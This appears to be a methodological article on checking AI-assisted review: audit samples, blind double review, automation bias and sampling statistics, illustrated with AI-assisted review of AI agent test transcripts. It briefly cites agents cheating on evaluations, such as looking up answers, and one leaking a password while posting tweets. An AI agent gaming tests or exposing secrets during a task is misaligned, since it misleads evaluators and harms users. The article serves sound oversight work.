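# Unassisted audit samples and blind double review as checks on AI-assisted evaluation

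## Assisted review and the two checks on it

In assisted review, a person judges an item while seeing an AI assistant's verdict, evidence or explanation. The item can be a mammogram, a legal document or an answer from another AI system. Organisations use assisted review because it saves time and may help reviewers catch problems they would miss alone. The risk is that a reviewer who relies on the assistant may overlook problems they would have caught without it.

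Two checks can measure that loss. An *unassisted audit sample* is a random fraction of the items, which people judge without AI help. In *blind double review*, two reviewers judge the same item without seeing each other's verdicts. Some designs also hide the assistant's verdict from both reviewers.

### Reading the transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal on its own, repeatedly choosing its next step and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The transcript of its attempt at a task contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' output. People read transcripts to find out what the agent did on the way to its result. For example, an agent taking a hacking test may have looked up the answer online, or one asked to post a file of tweets may have published a password that one of the tweets contained.

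Transcripts of agent tests are slow to read and often fill dozens of pages. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, analysed 6,390 of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had too many to read by hand, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Reading only a few works poorly when the behaviour is rare, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out about spot checks. If one transcript in a hundred contains a problem, more than a third of random samples of a hundred will contain none.

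Reviewers therefore use an AI assistant. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use the word *scanner* for any automated method of detecting patterns in such records, from a plain word search to a language model that follows a written rubric. In CAISI's system, the language model returns a score for each category of cheating it detects, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The message numbers let a person check the result, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making scanners cite the passage for this reason. In Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, a guide to the software Inspect Scout, the reviewer opens a result, reads the model's explanation and follows its links to the messages.

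In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this kind of help *rater assistance*, a term they also use for an AI that criticises an output or does part of the rating. Assisted review differs from triage, in which the AI ranks the transcripts and people read those at the top, so the ones at the bottom may never be read by a person. In assisted review a person reads every transcript, though they may not read it closely.

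### Automation bias

Automation bias is the acceptance of a machine's verdict without enough scrutiny. In a formal definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, Mosier and colleagues describe the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice.

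In transcript review, omission errors are the more troublesome kind. If the assistant leads a reviewer to flag a harmless transcript, whoever follows up the flag will probably discover the mistake. But when a reviewer passes a harmful transcript because the assistant raised nothing, there is no follow-up and the mistake goes uncorrected. The bias may also be worse for omissions, since according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* it is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

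Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, use four principles from research on survey coding to explain why a competent reviewer would defer in this way. People spare themselves mental effort, and agreeing is usually less work than correcting. They use shortcuts, such as judging an assistant on its first few suggestions. Trusting or liking a source can override reasoning about the case at hand. People also expect a system to be orderly, so they assume that a suggestion has some logic behind it even when it is wrong. As a result, reviewers can leave the machine's mistakes in place, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection. Reviewers can also overcorrect by changing suggestions that were right, and some people distrust algorithms from the start.

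When a reviewer defers to the assistant, the organisation loses a safeguard it believes it has. Suppose an assistant and an unaided reviewer each miss a quarter of all problems. If their misses are independent and the reviewer acts on everything either finds, only one problem in sixteen gets past both. If the reviewer looks only where the assistant points, at least a quarter get past. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same danger in prescribing, where software that warns doctors of errors can weaken their own search for errors or, at worst, replace it.

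An *assistant-induced miss* is a real problem that a reviewer misses in assisted review but would have caught unaided. Many misses are not assistant-induced, because some problems are too well hidden for the reviewer to find with or without the assistant.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. An organisation reviews 20,000 transcripts a month, of which 200 contain a serious problem. Its reviewers see the assistant's verdict on every transcript. They flag 400 as problems and clear the other 19,600.

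| Assisted verdict | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Cleared | 40 | 19,560 | 19,600 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Without the assistant, the same reviewers would catch 140 of the 200 problems and miss 60.

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that contain a real problem. *Sensitivity* (usually called recall in machine learning) is the share of real problems that a review catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real problems.

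| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 200 / 20,000 | 1% |
| Sensitivity of assisted review | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| Sensitivity of unaided review | 140 / 200 | 70% |
| Precision of assisted review | 160 / 400 | 40% |
| Share of cleared items with a real problem | 40 / 19,600 | about 0.2% |

On these figures the assistant is worth having, because it raises the monthly catch from 140 problems to 160. But this net gain of 20 doesn't show how many misses the assistant induced. Let *b* be the number of problems that the reviewers would catch both with and without help. Then 140 − *b* problems are assistant-induced misses, and 160 − *b* are caught only with help. Since there are 200 problems in all, *b* must be at least 140 + 160 − 200 = 100, and it cannot exceed 140. The number of assistant-induced misses is therefore anywhere from 0, in which case the assistant did no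 harm, to 40. If it is 40, the reviewers would have caught all 40 of the cleared problems by themselves, and the assistant helped them catch 60 others that they would have missed.

The right response depends on which of those two possibilities is true. An organisation whose assistant induces 40 misses a month has a good deal to gain, and might keep the assistant but change how reviewers use it. The change would bring no benefit if the assistant induces none.

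### Why assisted verdicts cannot reveal their own misses

Nobody at the organisation has all the figures in the first table. The staff know that they flagged 400 items and cleared 19,600. If they investigate every flagged item and reach the right answer each time, they also learn that 160 flags were sound and 240 were false alarms. They don't know about the 40 items they wrongly cleared, because nobody looks at an item again after it is cleared.

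The cleared items contain an unknown number of problems, *m*, so the sensitivity of assisted review is 160 / (160 + *m*). If *m* is 40, sensitivity is 80% and prevalence is 1%. If *m* is 400, sensitivity is 160 / 560, or about 29%, and prevalence is 2.8%. The organisation's records would be the same for any value of *m*, with monthly figures of 20,000 items, 400 flags and 160 confirmed problems.

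Collecting more assisted verdicts does not show whether they are accurate, and neither do the usual measures of agreement. Reviewers may increasingly agree with the assistant because it is improving, or because they have stopped checking it. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among reviewers may also overstate quality when several of them have seen the same machine suggestion, since they can all adopt the same error.

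Evaluators who use AI tools to review transcripts acknowledge that the tools can miss cases. CAISI had people validate each instance of successful cheating that it reported, but cautioned that "false negatives are still a possibility". AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) presents its automated monitor's counts as lower bounds, even though the institute tested the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand. When a scanner reports only its detections, Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to sample and review the non-detections as well.

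### How the two checks work

The organisation selects the transcripts for an unassisted audit sample at random. If staff chose transcripts that looked suspicious, their findings might not apply to the rest. Reviewers judge each transcript without seeing the assistant's verdict, its explanation or its links to particular messages. The organisation then compares their verdicts with the assisted ones. In the invented example, a random 1,000 of the 20,000 transcripts would contain about 10 real problems, of which assisted review would catch about 8 and unaided review about 7. A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance, so the organisation needs to choose the sample size carefully.

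In blind double review, two reviewers judge the same item without the second seeing the first's verdict. If their verdicts differ, at least one reviewer is wrong, and the organisation knows which transcript to reopen. It can then use *arbitration*, in which a third reviewer or a panel decides the disputed items. If the verdicts match, both may still be wrong, and this is more likely if both reviewers saw suggestions from the same assistant. Hiding the first verdict therefore removes only one source of influence. In a *non-blind second review*, the second reviewer sees the first verdict before judging and is tempted to agree with it, much as with a machine's suggestion.

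*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which several governments' institutes tested AI agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. Two language models judged the agents' actions, and people labelled the same transcripts. After feedback from an earlier round, the organisers kept the models' assessments off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. The assessments were still available for reference, so this safeguard was weaker than withholding them until each annotator had committed to a verdict.

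Both checks also need a *reference standard*, the procedure whose result is treated as correct when an organisation scores its reviews. An unaided reviewer's opinion should not be the standard by default, because unaided review misses 60 of the 200 problems in the invented example. A standard is easy to set for some questions, such as whether a command produced an error, which anyone can check. It is harder to set one for harm. For example, Seah and colleagues ask whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and reasonable annotators could disagree. For such subjective questions, AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests using several annotators.

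The reference standard can also pick up automation bias. Inspect Scout lets people record the correct answer while they look at the scanner's result, which Meridian Labs describes as a natural way to work. This is convenient for improving a scanner but a mistake when measuring its misses, because a person who sees the scanner's answer may repeat its error, and the error would then be counted as a correct result. Dubois and colleagues say raters should ideally be blind to both the scanner's output and the result the researcher hopes for.

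A supervisor can supplement either check by mixing *seeded items*, which have known answers, into the normal workload without announcing them. Seeding avoids disputes over the correct answer, but it measures performance only on the kinds of problem somebody thought to plant.

### Where the checks come from

Blind double review closely resembles the double reading used in many breast screening programmes, where two readers examine each mammogram and arbitration settles their disagreements. Later evidence of misses comes from *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen was read as clear. Some were visible on the earlier image and others grew afterwards, so not every interval cancer reflects a reading error.

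Survey offices encountered the problem of one reviewer influencing another in clerical work. A coder assigns a written answer, such as a description of someone's job, to a numbered category, and a second coder checks the choice. When the second coder sees the first code, survey statisticians call the check *dependent verification*, which is the non-blind second review described above. Beck and colleagues take their four principles from this work, replacing the first coder's choice with the AI's suggestion.

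The idea of the audit sample comes mainly from sampling inspection in factories. An inspector draws items at random from a batch, counts the defects and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. Financial auditors test invoices in a similar way. A factory inspector can often check a part with a gauge, but someone auditing a transcript has to rely on judgement and can miss the same problem that the first reviewer missed.

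## Choosing a design for the question asked

An organisation may want to know the *net effect* of an AI assistant, which is the number of problems its reviewers catch with the assistant minus the number they catch without it. It may also want to know how many problems reviewers miss because of the assistant. It has to decide which of these to measure before it designs an audit.

### Net effect and induced misses

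In the invented example, the net gain is 20 problems, and the number of induced misses could be from 0 to 40. Splitting the 200 problems by the assistant's verdict narrows that range. Suppose the assistant flags 150 and misses the other 50.

| Assistant's own verdict | Problems | Caught unaided | Caught with assistance | Net effect | Possible induced misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed | 50 | 30 | 15 | −15 | 15 to 30 |
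| Flagged | 150 | 110 | 145 | +35 | 0 to 5 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 160 | +20 | 15 to 35 |

With the assistant, reviewers catch 35 more of the problems it flags than they would alone, but 15 fewer of the problems it misses, which is only half as many as they would catch alone. The net gain of 20 does not show this loss.

The last column follows from these counts. On the 50 problems that the assistant misses, unaided reviewers catch 30 and assisted reviewers catch 15. Even if all of those 15 are among the 30, the other 15 are induced misses. There can be at most 30 induced misses, because unaided reviewers catch only 30 problems. On the other 150 problems, assisted reviewers miss only 5, so at most 5 misses are induced.

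Kallus (2022) proves a general version of this result in *What's the Harm?*. Let *u* be the share of problems in some group that reviewers catch unaided and *a* the share they catch with assistance. The share that are induced misses is at least *u* − *a* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *u* and 1 − *a*. For the 50 problems that the assistant misses, *u* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.3, so between 0.3 and 0.6 of them, or 15 to 30 problems, are induced misses.

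These limits do not narrow as the sample grows, because even with unlimited data an organisation would never observe the same decision both with and without assistance. Kallus shows that using more information about the items to split them more finely gives tighter limits. For example, the organisation could divide its transcripts further by length or type of task.

All of this requires the assistant's verdict on each audited item, so the organisation must run the assistant on every one and log the result, even when it hides that result from the reviewer. It should keep the verdict from the time of the original review, because a language model can give a different answer when it is run again.

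A confidence score is worth logging too. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to classify statements as true or false while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They measured how often people were right at each level of that estimate. From the resulting curve they predicted how accurate people and AI would be under five ways of dividing the work, and in a later experiment accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of every prediction. They could also estimate the effect of switching to a better AI model without testing people again. The method requires logged confidence scores and assumes that people respond to a given estimate in the same way under every arrangement.

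### Five designs

The table compares five ways of measuring what assistance does to a review.

| Design | Measures | Cannot measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Re-review of cleared items:** people judge a sample of them again without assistance | A minimum for the problems that assisted review missed | The net effect; problems that the auditors miss too | One unassisted review per sampled item |
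| **Random assignment:** chance decides whether the reviewer of each item has assistance | The net effect, overall and by the assistant's verdict | Which particular misses were induced | Few additional reviews, but some items go without assistance |
| **Paired review:** different people judge the same item with and without assistance | The net effect, and the items on which the two verdicts differ | The cause of a difference, unless there is a control | Two reviews per item, plus the control and arbitration |
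| **Before-and-after verdicts:** one reviewer gives a verdict before seeing the assistant's and another after | Changes of mind | The effect of assistance that reviewers see from the start | A changed interface and possibly some reviewing time |
| **Seeded items:** a supervisor plants problems with known answers | The share of planted problems that reviewers catch | How many real problems exist; kinds of problem that nobody planted | Building and renewing a stock of realistic items |

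Re-reviewing cleared items is the easiest design to start because it doesn't change the normal work. In the example, the 19,600 cleared transcripts contain 40 problems, of which the assistant missed 35 and flagged 5 that the reviewer then dismissed. If auditors catch problems at the usual unaided rates, they would find only about 25 of the 40, even after re-reviewing every cleared transcript. The organisation would then calculate the sensitivity of assisted review as 160 / 185, or about 86%, when it is 80%. The auditors would also spend nearly all their time on harmless transcripts, since only one cleared transcript in 490 contains a problem.

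This design is also biased against the assistant. It detects problems that assisted reviewers missed but not problems they caught only because of the assistant, so an organisation that relied on it alone could never discover that the assistant was useful.

### Assigning items at random

Random assignment allows a fair comparison because it gives both arms a similar mix of easy and hard items. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used it in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A scoring system recommends one or the other based on the person's age and criminal history. The judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of cases, but the researchers had it for all of them.

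Because the judge decided some cases without seeing the recommendation, the researchers could measure how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still went against it in roughly a quarter of the cases, and the rate of wrong decisions did not improve. If the researchers had looked only at cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, they might have attributed all of the agreement to its influence.

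When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it, just as nobody learns whether a cleared transcript contained a problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that random assignment reveals the difference in error rates between the arms even though each arm's error rate remains unknown.

Suppose an organisation randomly divides two months of work between an assisted and an unassisted arm, with 20,000 transcripts in each. It investigates every flag and confirms 160 problems in the assisted arm and 140 in the unassisted arm. It doesn't know how many problems either arm contained, but the two totals should be about equal, so reviewers in the assisted arm must have missed about 20 fewer. The organisation can make the same comparison among only the transcripts that the assistant cleared. It confirms 15 problems in these transcripts in the assisted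 arm and 30 in the unassisted arm, so here the assisted reviewers missed about 15 more. Investigators should not know which arm a flag came from, or they may try harder to confirm some flags than others.

Each transcript still needs only one reviewer. Reviewers in the unassisted arm work without the AI's help, but that arm can be much smaller than the assisted one. Because each transcript gets only one verdict, the organisation can only calculate Kallus's limits, not identify which transcripts were induced misses.

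### Two people on the same item, and the control they need

In paired review, an assisted and an unassisted reviewer judge the same item, so a difference between their judgments cannot be due to one having an easier item. Jain and colleagues used this design to test AI assistance in fact-checking. First, 475 people rated 1,918 AI-written sentences without help. The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance on the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, with separate raters for each form.

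Problems that only the unassisted reviewer finds in a paired review are not necessarily induced misses, because the two reviewers are different people. The assisted reviewer may be less skilled, or may have been tired that afternoon, and might have missed the same problems without any assistant.

Disagreement of this kind is common even among experts. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI help. Without it, their agreement was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For samples that surgeons need diagnosed during an operation, it was 0.37.

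The organisation can measure ordinary disagreement by having two people judge some of the items without assistance. Any problem that only one of them finds is then due to ordinary disagreement. The next table compares the two kinds of pair in the example, assuming that the reviewers' errors are independent within each row. For instance, of the 50 problems that the assistant misses, the unassisted reviewer catches 60% and the assisted reviewer misses 70%, so the unassisted reviewer alone finds 50 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21.

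| Assistant's own verdict | Problems | Found only by the unassisted reviewer in a mixed pair | Found only by the second reviewer in an unassisted pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed | 50 | 21 | 12 |
| Flagged | 150 | about 4 | about 29 |
| Total | 200 | about 25 | about 41 |

In a mixed pair, the unassisted reviewer finds about 25 problems that the assisted reviewer misses. When neither reviewer is assisted, the second finds about 41 that the first misses, so the 25 is not strong evidence against the assistant by itself. On the same assumption, the assisted reviewer would have missed about 9 of the 25 even without the assistant.

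The totals also don't show that the assistant is harmless. They are lower for mixed pairs because assisted reviewers miss so few of the problems the assistant flags. Among the problems the assistant misses, the unassisted reviewer finds 21 that the assisted reviewer doesn't, compared with 12 found by only that reviewer in an unassisted pair. The difference of 9 is the sign of induced misses. It is smaller than the loss of 15 in the earlier table because the unassisted reviewer catches only 60% of these problems, and 60% of 15 is 9.

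Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Some problems are hard for everyone, so two unassisted reviewers will often miss the same ones, and the second will find fewer than 41 that the first missed. The organisation therefore has to measure the disagreement in unassisted pairs rather than calculate it from a formula. It should choose the items for those pairs at random from the same sample and use the same pool of reviewers.

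### One reviewer, before and after

Asking one person for both the unaided and the AI-assisted verdict removes differences between people from the comparison. It also seems to match the definition of an induced miss, which depends on what the same reviewer would have caught unaided. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the usual form, called "Update", in which people decide, then see the AI's prediction and may revise their decision.

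But committing to a verdict before seeing the assistant's output changes how people use it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had committed first. The eight who committed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and changed their minds in just 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

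The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more often, including when it was wrong, so an organisation that found so few revisions could wrongly conclude that its assistant has little influence. I expect this difference to matter most for omissions. A reviewer who knows that the assistant has raised nothing may skim the transcript, while one who must commit to a judgement first has a reason to read it properly. The design may therefore prevent the misses it is meant to count.

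That can make it a good way of working, especially as Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in the time people spent, though their sample was too small to rule one out. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may report the provisional verdict strategically or exaggerate it if the organisation uses it for anything.

Researchers can avoid the commitment effect by separating the two verdicts by several weeks. In the lung pathology trial, each pathologist judged every case twice, four weeks apart, and half of the pathologists began with the AI. In 477 of the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it. In 32 pairs, the reverse was true.

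Counting how often people agree with wrong AI predictions can easily overstate automation bias. In the trial, the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's answer matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. The unaided readings showed that in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. Without the unaided readings, all 93 might have been attributed to automation bias.

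Even a change from right to wrong doesn't prove that the AI influenced the reader, because people don't always give the same answer to the same case. In at least 19 of the 32 such changes in the trial, the AI's prediction was correct, so the pathologists were not copying an error in those cases. The matching control is a repeat reading by the same person, with no assistance either time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had no such control. It asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, experts shown a wrong AI estimate changed an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one. The paper calls this the rate of automation bias, but some of those answers might also have changed on a second unaided reading.

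### Seeded items and threat image projection

Airports have the most established system of seeded items. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags and record each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats detected. European Union rules require more training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

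Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport to find how many a screener must see before the hit rate reflects the screener more than luck. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for the screener, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 planted threats.

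The number rose over the four years as average hit rates climbed towards the maximum, leaving smaller differences between screeners to measure. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the stock images. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations and advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher hit rates did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect some real skill at detection. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted threats. A score of 90% on seeded items therefore does not mean that a reviewer catches 90% of real problems.

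One reason is that the planted threats can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged about a third unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for these signs instead of for threats. A planted problem in a transcript could be just as easy to spot, for example because the agent's writing style changes abruptly. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners must find.

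Seeding also makes problems more common, and people find common things more reliably than rare ones. If the organisation in the example planted 600 problems a month, about 4% of its transcripts would contain a problem instead of 1%. That may improve the reviewers' work, which is one reason airports use seeding, but the hit rate then reflects how reviewers perform when they see problems more often than they would without seeding. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms. To measure those, the organisation needs to include some transcripts it knows to be harmless.

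Seeding can be combined with automated help. For the US Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn evaluated threat image projection on a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. In assisted review, the seeds must include problems that the assistant misses. If it flags every planted problem, the results show only whether reviewers act on its flags. To measure the net effect of assistance, a supervisor can show each seed to some randomly chosen reviewers with assistance and to the others without it.

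### A rule for choosing

The choice of design should depend on the decision the organisation has to make. To decide whether to keep the assistant, it needs to know the net effect and should assign items at random. To find out whether problems are getting past its reviewers now, it can re-review cleared items straight away. Paired review, with unassisted pairs as a control, suits decisions about how reviewers should use the assistant, such as whether to show them its verdict on transcripts it clears. Before-and-after verdicts suit organisations that make reviewers commit to a verdict before seeing the assistant's, or are thinking of doing so. Seeded items are for supervising individual reviewers between audits.

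An organisation that can run only one design should normally choose random assignment and log the assistant's verdict on every item. It will learn the net effect of assistance and where the losses occur, and it can bound the number of induced misses. If withholding assistance from even a small share of items would be too dangerous, it should re-review cleared items instead, since every item still gets an assisted review.

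## Drawing the audit sample and weighting the results

An organisation that re-reviews a random sample of cleared items should work in this order:

1. List every item that the audit covers, such as all of September's transcripts, and remove duplicates.
2. Collect a final assisted verdict on every item and lock it against changes.
3. Draw the sample from the list with a random number generator, keeping the generator's starting number so that someone else can repeat the draw.
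4. Send the selected items, without the earlier verdicts, to auditors who work unassisted.

The draw comes after the verdicts so that nobody knows during the review which transcripts the auditors will check. Reviewers who knew would read those transcripts more carefully than the rest, and the audit would understate their misses. Locking the verdicts stops anyone from quietly correcting one after the draw. Drawing from the complete list keeps awkward items eligible for the audit, such as a transcript that was too long for the assistant to process, which may be more likely than most to contain a problem.

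Random assignment has to reverse this order. The organisation must decide whether to withhold the assistant before the reviewer starts, so it must randomly assign each transcript to an arm before anyone opens it. Reviewers will notice that the assistant is missing, but the organisation can still prevent them from moving a transcript to the other arm after seeing it. It should also count every transcript in its assigned arm, even if the reviewer consulted the assistant anyway. Otherwise hard transcripts could end up in the assisted arm. (A later section deals with people who decline unassisted work.) In paired review the draw can still come last, because a different person gives the unassisted verdict.

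### Verification bias

*Verification bias* arises when the verdict on an item affects whether anyone checks it. In the invented example, the organisation investigates all 400 flags and confirms 160 problems. Its estimate of sensitivity depends on how it looks for the 40 problems among the 19,600 cleared transcripts.

Suppose software gives each cleared transcript a suspicion score, and the 1,960 transcripts with the highest scores contain 30 of the 40 missed problems. The next table gives the average result of several ways of checking, assuming auditors find every problem in the transcripts they read. The true sensitivity is 80%.

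| Cleared transcripts that auditors check | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| A random 1,000, without scaling up the result | 2 | 99% |
| Some of the 1,960 most suspicious, scaled up to 19,600 | 300 | 35% |
| Some of the other 17,640, scaled up to 19,600 | 11 | 94% |
| A random 1,000, scaled up to 19,600 | 40 | 80% |

A convenience sample can bias the estimate of misses in either direction. Staff will overestimate misses if they pick transcripts that seem worth a second look, and will probably underestimate them if they pick short, simple ones.

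Auditing only one reviewer's work is no safer. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, observed barristers sorting documents for a lawsuit in Ireland. At one stage, three barristers working on the same category marked 97%, 15% and 3% of their batches as relevant, so an audit of any one of them would have revealed little about the other two.

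Verification bias is well known in medical research because doctors often give the definitive test only to patients who screen positive. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, this inflates sensitivity and understates *specificity*, the share of healthy patients (or harmless items) that a test passes. In the table's second row, 240 of the 1,238 harmless transcripts the organisation checked were false alarms, so specificity appears to be 81% when it is 99%.

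The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, takes the rate of disease among the checked patients with a given test result and applies it to the unchecked patients with the same result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to several screening tests at once. The last row of the table applies the Begg and Greenes correction to cleared transcripts. However, the correction is unreliable when there are few misses to find. A random sample of 1,000 cleared transcripts contains two missed problems on average, but about one such sample in eight contains none, and the estimated sensitivity is then 100%. If the sample contains four, the estimate is 67%.

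A related bias arises when people check flagged and cleared items by different standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray examination of their arteries. The researchers treated the other 74 as free of clots because no evidence of one appeared later. Checking positive results with a better test than negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An organisation risks the same error if it investigates flags thoroughly but gives cleared transcripts only a quick second reading.

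### Strata and weights

The organisation can still use suspicion scores to direct its auditors. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the items into groups (strata), here by suspicion score, and draws a random sample from each. It can sample the suspicious stratum more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it adds up the results.

The correction is to divide each finding by the probability that the draw would select that item:

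estimated misses = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

The sum runs over the audited items. For item *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the auditors find a problem and 0 if they don't, and *π*ᵢ is the item's selection probability. If auditors read one in five transcripts in a stratum, each problem they find there counts as five. A problem with selection probability *π* appears in a fraction *π* of all possible samples and counts 1/*π* each time, so it counts once on average. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

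Suppose the auditors can read 1,000 of the 19,600 cleared transcripts, and they draw 364 from the 1,960 suspicious ones and 636 from the other 17,640. The selection probabilities are 18.6% and 3.6%, so each problem found counts as 5.4 problems in the suspicious stratum and 27.7 in the other. If the auditors find six problems in the suspicious stratum and none in the other, the estimate is 32 misses. If they find five in the suspicious stratum and one in the other, it is 55. Without the weights, the organisation would scale six problems in 1,000 transcripts up to 19,600 and report 118 in both cases.

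The split of 364 and 636 gives the smallest *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true number due to random sampling. For a stratum of *N* items, of which a share *p* contain a problem and auditors read *n*, the squared standard error is approximately *N*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding these squares across the strata gives the squared standard error of the whole estimate. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that this total is smallest when *n* is proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. That product is about 241 for the suspicious stratum and 420 for the other, so the suspicious stratum should get 241/661 of the audits, or 364 in 1,000.

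| Audits of the 1,960 suspicious transcripts | Audits of the other 17,640 | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 900 | 28 |
| 364 | 636 | 21 |
| 500 | 500 | 22 |
| 900 | 100 | 43 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 also has a standard error of about 28, so dividing the items into strata gains almost nothing if each stratum is audited in proportion to its size. Sampling the suspicious stratum more heavily helps, but sampling it too heavily is worse than ignoring the scores.

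Neyman's rule requires the share of problems in each stratum, which the organisation doesn't know before the audit. It can estimate the shares from the last audit or a small pilot. Rough estimates are enough, because dividing the sample equally among the strata is nearly as good as the best split. The best split still leaves a standard error of 21 on an estimate of 40. The next section covers how many audits an organisation needs.

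### Suspicion scores and blind spots

The assistant's suspicion scores could be a poor guide to the problems it missed. In the example, the assistant failed to flag 35 of the 40 problems among the cleared transcripts. Whatever led it to overlook them may also lead it to give them low scores.

With the weights, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If all 40 problems were in the supposedly unsuspicious stratum, the estimate's standard error under the split of 364 and 636 would be about 33 instead of 21.

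But the weights cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. If the organisation spent all 1,000 audits on the suspicious stratum, it would estimate 30 misses on average when there were 40, and none if the score had ranked every miss low. The calculated standard error would be misleadingly small in both cases, because it describes only the sampled stratum. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes the general requirement that every kind of item have a non-negligible chance of selection. A very small chance also causes trouble, because a single problem found in a transcript with a selection probability of one in a thousand would add 1,000 to the estimate.

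Information that doesn't come from the assistant is therefore useful for forming strata. The organisation could use the output of a different company's model, transcript length, task type or the time the reviewer spent on each item.

### Prediction-powered inference

The organisation also has the assistant's verdict on all 20,000 transcripts. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines many cheap machine verdicts with a small random sample of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the machine's accuracy. To estimate the share of items that contain a problem, the formula is:

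estimated share = (average machine verdict on the unlabelled items) + (average of human label minus machine verdict on the labelled items)

Each verdict or label is 1 for a problem and 0 for none. The second term estimates the machine's average error from items for which people's answers are available. Song and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

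Suppose 200 of the 20,000 transcripts (1%) have problems, and the assistant flags 500 (2.5%), 150 of them correctly. People label a random 1,000 transcripts without its help. If they make no mistakes, they find 10 with problems on average, while the assistant flags an average of 25 in the same sample. The average difference is −1.5 percentage points, and adding it to the assistant's 2.5% gives the correct 1%.

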